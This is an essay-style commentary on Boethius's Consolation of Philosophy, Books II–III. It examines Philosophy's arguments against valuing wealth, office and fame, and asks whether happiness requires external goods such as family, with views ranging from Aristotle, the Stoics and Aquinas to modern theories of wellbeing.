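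The reply about the flute shows what is wrong with Philosophy's second argument. She expects wealth to produce self-control, but its proper effect is to pay for things, and it does that well. Medicine would fail the same test, since it makes people physicians without making them less greedy. Her first argument has an even worse consequence. Wicked people have reason, so by her rule about opposites, reason could not be good in its own nature. Yet in II.5 she called human beings godlike because they have it.

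Seneca answers that a flute helps a musician only to perform, while his art is what makes him a musician. He says a human life has no such division, because the good of a person and the good of his life are the same. He replies to the example of doctors and pilots that their skills were never meant to produce greatness of soul. An Aristotelian would reject both answers, since he thinks things other than virtue can make a life better.

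In *Seneca on Moral Improvement through Dialectical Study*, Shogry agrees that Seneca's defence would probably not persuade a Peripatetic, but thinks it was not meant to. Seneca opens the letter by confessing that he blushes when smart travellers see him in a farmer's cart. He believes that wealth is not a good, but not yet securely. Shogry connects this with Chrysippus's advice that Stoic teachers should cautiously present opposing arguments to their pupils and then refute them, so that nobody could shake the pupils later.

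The prisoner needs much the same help, because he used to live by Philosophy's maxims and no longer does. But Philosophy leaves out half of Chrysippus's method. She never mentions the flute, so the prisoner would have no reply ready when somebody else brought it up.

An older and more moderate position survives. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates asks a boy named Cleinias what good it does to own things. A carpenter gets nothing from his tools and timber if he never works with them, and he does damage if he uses them badly. The same goes for money, health, strength and honour, which help only those who know how to use them. A foolish man does less harm if he is poor and weak, because he has less to do it with. Socrates concludes that such things are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that only wisdom is good and only ignorance bad.

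This is enough to make wealth and office instrumental goods, which benefit a person who uses them well. It supports Philosophy's statement that Fortune's gifts have no natural excellence, but not her further claim that nothing in them is worth desiring. On Socrates's account, a wise man does more good with money than without it, so he has a reason to want some. Even Seneca counts riches as "advantages", things that bring more use than trouble, though he keeps the word "good" for what brings no trouble.

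### Fame

At the start of II.7 the prisoner interrupts to say that Philosophy knows he had little ambition for worldly success. He wanted the chance to act, so that his virtue would not waste away from disuse. This is a good reply to II.6 because it treats office as a means of exercising virtue, and Aristotle had also held that virtue needs resources to act.

Philosophy does not answer Boethius's stated reason for seeking office. She says that talented minds which have not yet reached perfect virtue can still be drawn by the love of glory, and she spends the rest of the chapter on glory. She may have recognized that desire in him, since in II.3 he did not dispute her account of the crowds cheering at his sons' consulship. But his stated reason would hold even if nobody ever heard what he had done.

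Her case against fame starts from the astronomical fact that the earth is no bigger than a point compared with the heavens. According to Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer and geographer, known living things inhabit only about a quarter of the earth, and seas, marshes and deserts take up much of that. The nations that share the rest differ in language and customs, and one people punishes what another praises. Cicero wrote that in his day the fame of Rome had not crossed the Caucasus, so a single Roman's fame could hardly spread further.

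Time shrinks fame further. Many famous men have no surviving record, and the records that survive perish too. A moment is a definite fraction of ten thousand years (one second is about one part in 315 billion), but ten thousand years is not a fraction of eternity. In modern notation, fame that lasts *n* years fills *n*/*T* of a period of *T* years, and this fraction approaches zero as *T* grows without limit, however large *n* is.

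Philosophy is right that even long-lasting fame is negligible compared with eternity, but so is everything else that ends. The courage of the man who bit off his tongue was just as brief by that comparison, and she does not think it worthless. Her conclusion that fame is worthless follows only if a thing's worth depends on how much space or time it fills.

Two modern philosophers have attacked that premise. In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel considers the complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replies that, if so, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will not matter then. He adds that if a life of seventy years is absurd, it would be no less absurd if it lasted forever or if we were big enough to fill the universe. Similarly, if the glory of being praised by a crowd is worthless, it would still be worthless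 if the crowd were far larger.

Guy Kahane, in "Our Cosmic Insignificance" (2014), distinguishes a thing's value from its significance, which depends on what else of value exists. Empty space has no value, so its size cannot make us insignificant. If human beings were the only creatures in the universe whose lives had value, they would matter enormously on a cosmic scale. If the universe is full of other intelligent life, they are less significant, though each life is worth just as much. Philosophy could accept all of this. Her universe contains God, and a consul's reputation may well be insignificant compared with God, but that comparison does not depend on astronomy.

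The argument from scale works better against people who want their names known everywhere and forever. They cannot have that, and some may want fame less once they realize it.

Philosophy also objects to acting well for the sake of applause, because a man who does so gives up the worth of a good conscience for other people's talk. She tells of someone who called himself a philosopher out of vanity. A critic said he would believe it if the man could bear insults patiently. The man put up with them for a while and then asked, "*Now*, do you see that I am a philosopher?" The critic answered that he would have believed it if the man had kept quiet.

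Finally she asks what fame could do for the dead. If death is the end, there is nobody left for the glory to belong to. If the soul survives and goes to heaven, it will not care about anything on earth. But people want things for reasons other than enjoying them. In I.4 the prisoner says he has written down the truth about his case so that later generations will know it. He could reasonably want this for his sons' sake, or because the charges were false, without expecting to enjoy it after his death.

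### What bad fortune is good for

In II.8, Philosophy says that she is not at war with Fortune, and that bad fortune is more useful to people than good. Good fortune deceives them by looking like happiness. Bad fortune shows them how fragile that happiness was, makes them sober and alert, and often drags them back towards the true good as if with grappling irons.

She is right to say only "often". *Extreme wealth loss and subsequent mental well-being among adults aged ≥50 years* reports that people who had lost a great deal of their wealth had more symptoms of depression and lower life satisfaction in China, the United States and Mexico. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the link. A loss can also make a person both sadder and wiser. Still, someone in deep depression may be unable to learn, as the prisoner was when Philosophy first found him.

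Bad fortune, like money, is therefore useful to people who can make something of it. Philosophy judges it here by its usefulness, but in II.6 she condemned Fortune's gifts because they do not make everyone who receives them good, a standard that bad fortune would also fail.

Philosophy finishes by telling the prisoner that his fall has already shown him who his true friends are. While he was powerful, he could not tell them from the false ones, who left when Fortune did. Philosophy tells him to stop looking for his lost wealth, because "in true friends thou hast found the most precious of all riches."

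## Can a person be happy without external goods?

True friends are external goods, and people can lose them. When Philosophy calls them the most precious of riches at the end of Book II, she seems to take back part of what she said in II.6, that nothing in Fortune's sphere is truly worth desiring. By Boethius's time, philosophers had argued for more than eight centuries about whether a good person can be happy without such things. Much of their disagreement comes from three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

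1. Virtue is enough to make a person happy.
2. A happy person lacks nothing good.
3. A virtuous person can lack good things, such as health or living children.

Aristotle gave up the first claim, the Stoics gave up the third, and Cicero's friend Antiochus gave up the second.

### Aristotle, the Stoics and Antiochus

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle rejects honour as the highest good because it depends on the people who bestow it, and he suspects that the good is something of a man's own and "not easily taken from him." Philosophy would agree, but she goes further and says that nobody can lose the highest good at all. Aristotle also doubts that virtue is enough for happiness. A man could have virtue and still sleep through his life or suffer terribly, and nobody would call him happy except to defend a theory at all costs.

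Aristotle therefore says that happiness is virtuous activity over a complete life, and that this activity needs equipment. People use friends, money and political power as instruments, which is close to the prisoner's reason for seeking office. Other goods, such as good children, are not instruments, but a man whose good children have died has lost some of the lustre of happiness, even if he can still act well. Aristotle's example is Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered into old age and then lost his sons and his city.

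Even so, Aristotle does not want happiness to rise and fall with "fortune's wheel", as W. D. Ross translates him, because that would make the happy man a chameleon. Virtuous activity lasts better than anything else people do. A good man makes the best of what he has, as a good shoemaker makes the best shoes he can from the hides he is given. He can never become miserable, because he will never do anything hateful or mean, but he will not be blessed if he meets with fortunes like Priam's. Aristotle also says that nobody calls a man happy who ends as Priam did, and that many great misfortunes can move a man from his happy state. These statements count against the view of some readers that Priam stays happy and loses only some further bliss. Aristotle leaves room for a condition that is neither happy nor miserable, which fits the prisoner well.

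The Stoics thought this made happiness depend too much on Fortune. In *De Finibus*, a dialogue on the highest good, Cicero reports that Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism, taught that virtue is enough for a happy life because nothing else is good. Cicero admires the consistency of this view but does not say whether it is true.

A Stoic still has reason to eat and to send for a doctor. The Stoic speaker in Cicero's dialogue argues that every living creature is attached from birth to itself and to whatever preserves it. Health, food and family suit human nature, so it is reasonable to choose them even though having them adds nothing to happiness. The Stoics called such things preferred indifferents. The same speaker compares the wise man to an archer who does everything he can to aim straight, and who has done his part even if a gust of wind carries the arrow away.

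The comparison works better for archery than for family life. An archer may care only about shooting well, since the target doesn't otherwise matter. But a father who nurses a sick child wants the child to recover, and he would think it strange to be told that nursing well had given him all the good there was to get.

Antiochus tried to keep what was right in both views. He held that virtue is enough for a happy life but not for the happiest one. His spokesman in *De Finibus* asks Cicero to compare two men, supposing them equally wise. Quintus Metellus saw three sons become consuls and a fourth praetor, and all four were safe when he died. Regulus died in enemy hands from hunger and lack of sleep. Surely Metellus was happier. The prisoner could have compared his own life in 522 with his life in prison in the same way.

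The spokesman tells Cicero that bodily goods such as health add a little to a happy life, but virtue outshines them as the sun outshines the stars. He places friends and relations outside the highest good, though caring for them properly is part of it, because that is an exercise of virtue. So the happiest life strictly needs a sound body, and it needs friends only as people towards whom a good man does his duty. The spokesman says that Polycrates, a tyrant who died on a cross, would have suffered great evils without being miserable if he had been wise.

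Cicero replies that nobody can be happier than a happy man. This assumes that happiness does not come in degrees, but Aristotle himself says that great good fortune makes a life happier. Cicero has more sympathy for Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor, whom other philosophers attacked for praising the line "Fortune, not wisdom, rules the life of man." In *Whether Virtue Alone Be Sufficient for a Happy Life*, the last book of the *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero calls the line feeble but consistent, since Fortune does have great power over how well people live if many goods depend on it.

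### Boethius's two views

Boethius seems to give two answers. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Boethius, John Marenbon calls them a complex and a simple view of the highest good. On the complex view, which runs from Book II into the first part of Book III, the true goods are the virtues and sufficiency (having enough). Riches, status, power and sensual pleasure are ornamental and worth little, while family and friends are worth a good deal. The imprisoned Boethius can still be happy by living an austere life of virtue and wisdom. On the simple view, which begins in III.10, perfect happiness is God, whom changes of fortune cannot affect.

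Philosophy gets from one to the other by asking what people want from Fortune's gifts. In III.2 she defines happiness as a state made perfect by the presence of all good things. Everyone is looking for it, she says, but like a drunk man who cannot find his way home. The next five chapters explain how they go wrong:

| What people pursue | What they want from it | Why it fails, according to Philosophy |
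|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Sufficiency | The rich still feel hunger and cold, and they need protection for their money (III.3) |
| Office | Respect | Foreigners do not revere a consul, and high rank exposes a bad man to more contempt (III.4) |
| Kingship | Power | A king rules nobody beyond his borders and fears the people he frightens (III.5) |
| Glory | Renown | Crowds often praise the wrong people, and praise adds nothing to a good conscience (III.6) |
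| Pleasure | Joy | Bodily pleasure begins in restlessness and ends in regret (III.7) |

The prisoner admits that even when he was rich, he was never free from some uneasiness. But Philosophy holds money to a very high standard. She grants that it relieves hunger but objects that it does not abolish it. The same is true of food, which is still good to have.

In III.9 she says that all these pursuits fail for the same reason, which is that people divide what is really one thing:

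1. Whatever is sufficient in itself lacks no power, because if it were weak it would need outside help.
2. Whatever has both sufficiency and power deserves respect.
3. Whatever has all three must have renown, or it would lack something.
4. Whatever has all four must be joyful.
5. So sufficiency, power, respect, renown and joy differ in name but are the same in substance.

The third step confuses deserving renown with having it, although Philosophy said in II.7 that many great men have been forgotten. The conclusion also goes beyond the earlier steps, which show at most that whatever has one of these goods completely has them all. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, but having equal sides and having equal angles are different properties.

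Lady Philosophy has a better point about people who pursue one good at the expense of the rest. She says that a man who cares only for money puts up with weakness and contempt to keep it, and is then too weak to be independent. This is a good reason to want several goods together, but it doesn't support her claim that they are all the same good.

In III.10 Philosophy argues that this single perfect good exists. Anything imperfect falls short of something perfect, and people enjoy imperfect happiness, so there must be a perfect happiness. Nothing better than God can be conceived, so perfect good must be in him. If he had received it from elsewhere, its source would be better than he is, and if it were distinct from him, he would not be the highest good. Therefore God is happiness, and people become happy by sharing in his divinity. The first step is doubtful because a thing can be imperfect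 by falling short of a definition, as every drawn circle does, even if nothing perfect of its kind exists.

Marenbon also points out that if perfect happiness is God, the prisoner still needs to know how he can come to have it. Philosophy sometimes speaks as if knowing that God is happiness would be enough, and soon afterwards as if acting well were what mattered. In Wiitala's volume, Antonio Donato connects this with a tension that Boethius inherited from the Neoplatonists, late ancient followers of Plato. They thought each person had a divine self, which nothing in the material world affects, and a material self with a body and a life story. Earlier Neoplatonists could identify with the divine self while their material self still enjoyed respect, but Boethius had to do so while awaiting execution.

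### The wife, the sons and the father-in-law

The two views conflict most sharply over the prisoner's family. In II.4 Philosophy comforts him by reminding him that his wife, his sons and Symmachus are safe, though he can lose all of them. A page later she argues that nothing a person can lose is the highest good. If his family is part of his happiness, Fortune can take some of it away, but if it is not, it is hard to see why their safety should console him.

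By III.7 Philosophy speaks less warmly of families. She grants that a wife and children should be a delight, but she recalls a man who was tormented by his sons and quotes Euripides' remark that the childless are fortunate in their misfortune. In the play, the lines make almost the opposite point. She also admits that the prisoner's own sons have never troubled him this way, so the warning hardly applies to him.

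One way to remove the conflict is to deny that a loss is bad in itself. Philosophy's remark that "nothing is wretched, but thinking makes it so" suggests this, and it agrees with the Stoic teaching that people's judgements about events disturb them, rather than the events themselves. Part of her evidence is that many people would feel close to heaven with a fraction of what the prisoner has left. This shows that people judge the same circumstances differently, but not that none of them judges correctly. The remark would also undermine Philosophy's own case. If thinking a life happy made it so, a miser delighted with his gold would be happy, and she could not tell the prisoner that he is mistaken about happiness.

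Walz takes the remark as one stage in a treatment. He reads Book II as an anaesthetic, a mild Stoicism that numbs the prisoner to Fortune's gifts so that Philosophy can operate in Book III. Philosophy first persuades the prisoner that human beings own and control nothing in Fortune's world, then that Fortune's gifts are good or bad only because people deem them so, and finally that he should not think any of them good in themselves. On this reading, Philosophy need not believe everything she says in Book II.

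Walz also argues that Philosophy deliberately leaves friendship out, and that she never meant the prisoner to become numb to the people he loves. A friend starts as a separate person and becomes another self, so friendship draws the prisoner out of his isolation. The poem at the end of Book II supports this reading, since it praises the love that binds the stars, marriages and friends. So does III.2, which counts the most sacred kind of friendship under virtue. But in II.4 Philosophy describes what the prisoner still has as "Fortune's better gifts". That fits Marenbon's account, in which family and friends have real worth but Fortune can still take them away.

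Philosophy could also answer, with Antiochus, that the prisoner's happiness includes loving Symmachus as he should, but not Symmachus's survival. Fortune cannot take that love from him even if Symmachus is killed, as he soon was by Theodoric. This explains why a bereaved man need not become a worse person or waste his life. But people who love someone want that person to live, and Aristotle thought it "a very unfriendly doctrine" that the fortunes of friends make no difference to happiness. Philosophy agrees with him at least once, when she allows that his wife's tears lessen the prisoner's happiness.

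Perhaps Boethius left the conflict there on purpose. Joel Relihan reads the work as ironic and thinks the prisoner keeps taking control of the conversation. *Self-Deception, Despair, and Healing in Boethius' Consolation* (Brown 2025) describes Relihan's suggestion that the strong medicine Philosophy promises is the hemlock that killed Socrates. On Relihan's reading, she never gives it, and the prisoner turns from her to Christian prayer. Brown answers that she does give it, by teaching him that his good lies only in union with God.

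Marenbon takes a middle position. He replies to Relihan that Philosophy's main ideas agree with the metaphysics in Boethius's theological treatises, so Boethius can hardly have meant them as a joke. But Marenbon also thinks that her positions are incompatible with one another and that Boethius knew it. A reviewer of his book on Boethius found this fairly convincing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Philosophy looks like a goddess when she arrives, but she is human and has limits. If Marenbon is right, Boethius gave us good reason to take III.10 seriously without expecting us to forget the passage about the prisoner's wife in II.4.

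### Aquinas divides the question

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, found a way to keep both views. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 2) he draws on the *Consolation* to argue that happiness does not consist in wealth, honour, fame or power. He quotes Philosophy's remark about spending and hoarding to argue against wealth. He then gives four reasons that apply to all external goods: bad people can have them, their owners may still lack wisdom or health, they can harm their owners, and they come mostly from outside causes and often from luck. He concludes that no created thing can satisfy the human will, because it wants goodness without limit, which is found only in God.

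In question 4, article 7, Aquinas asks whether happiness requires external goods. He answers that there are two kinds of happiness:

- Imperfect happiness is the kind people can have in this life. It consists in virtuous activity, and it needs external goods as instruments, because people have bodies to feed and need means to act.
- Perfect happiness consists in seeing God. It needs no external goods, since they serve an animal life that the blessed no longer lead.

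Aquinas also fills the gap that Marenbon found in III.10. He holds that God is happiness by nature and that human beings share in this happiness by seeing God. In question 5 he acknowledges that happiness in this life is vulnerable. Illness can destroy the knowledge on which a contemplative life depends, and misfortune can hinder many acts of virtue, although a good man can always act virtuously by bearing it well.

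In terms of the three claims, Aquinas holds that perfect happiness lacks nothing, but that happiness in this life always lacks something. This is probably the best answer a Christian reader could give the prisoner. He has lost some of the happiness available to him now, but none of the happiness he hopes for. But Aquinas relies on God's promise of eternal life, while Philosophy tries to console the prisoner without appealing to Christian revelation. A reader who does not expect to see God is left with imperfect happiness, which Aquinas, like Aristotle, thinks requires external goods.

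### Modern theories of wellbeing

Philosophers now usually ask what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted their answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists say that wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain. They would agree with Philosophy that a consulship is not in itself part of happiness, and that a prisoner who learned to be cheerful would have lost less than one who grieved. But they would say that the delighted miser is doing well while his delight lasts, and that the cord round Boethius's forehead was bad for him, however wise he was.

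On a desire theory, a person's life goes well when he gets what he wants. Wealth, office and family are good for anyone who wants them. So is a cleared name, even if it comes after death, since a wish can come true without anyone enjoying it. Many desire theorists count only what people would want if they were fully informed. Philosophy can reply that everyone already wants the true good and pursues riches by mistake. That is plausible for some riches, but many people who know all about marriage and children still want them. Paul DiRado, also in Wiitala's volume, suggests that she is changing the point of view. A man who sees himself as one mortal animal among others will think of happiness as satisfied preferences, but if he sees himself as a place where God's goodness can appear in the world, he will think of it as sharing in that goodness.

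On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, usually including friendship, knowledge and achievement. This is closest to the complex view in Book II, since family is good in itself and not just for the pleasure it gives. But the items on the list are separate goods, so anyone who accepts the theory must reject III.9. They can then say, as most people would, that the prisoner's life is going well in some ways and badly in others.

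All these theories make wellbeing a matter of degree. Most modern philosophers therefore side with Antiochus against Cicero and see no reason to call a life a failure because it lacks something good. Philosophy could answer that wellbeing is not what she means by happiness. But then a person might reasonably care about his wellbeing too, and Fortune would have power over that.

### Whether to want what one can lose

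In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), Martha Nussbaum argues against the view that it is wise not to set one's heart on external goods, even if they make a life better. She thinks that love, friendship and political activity are valuable in themselves, and that they can always be lost because they depend by nature on other people and on the world. Someone who gives them up to be safe therefore has a poorer life. Elsewhere she discusses Odysseus, who turned down a goddess's offer of immortality to go home to a wife who would grow old, and she argues that courage would mean little to a being who had nothing to lose.

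Isaiah Berlin makes a related charge in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958). He compares giving up every desire that other people can frustrate to escaping the pain of a wounded leg by cutting it off instead of healing it. He adds that if freedom meant having no frustrated desires, a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want only what he allowed. By that definition, Theodoric would have made Boethius freer if he had broken his will completely.

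Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that changes without the person noticing because what he wanted is out of reach. He distinguishes it from deliberately training one's own character, as the Stoics did, which he thinks is compatible with autonomy. One sign of sour grapes is that people disparage what they cannot have instead of learning to value what they can have. Philosophy often disparages external goods in Book II, and Boethius has just lost all the ones she disparages.

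Philosophy's best reply to the charge of sour grapes is that the prisoner already held these beliefs in his good years, so he did not adopt them because of his fall. She asks him to notice that he wanted wealth for the sake of sufficiency and that it never gave him that. Her argument does not rest on his being unable to get the wealth back. Giving up a means that does not work is not like losing a leg. None of this excuses Theodoric, because taking something from a man can wrong him even if he no longer wants it.

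The reply works for wealth, office and fame, which people often want for the sake of something else, but it doesn't work for the prisoner's wife. He did not marry her as a means to joy, to be replaced if he found a more reliable one. Even if he accepted the argument in III.10 that perfect joy is in God, he would still have a reason to want her to stop crying.
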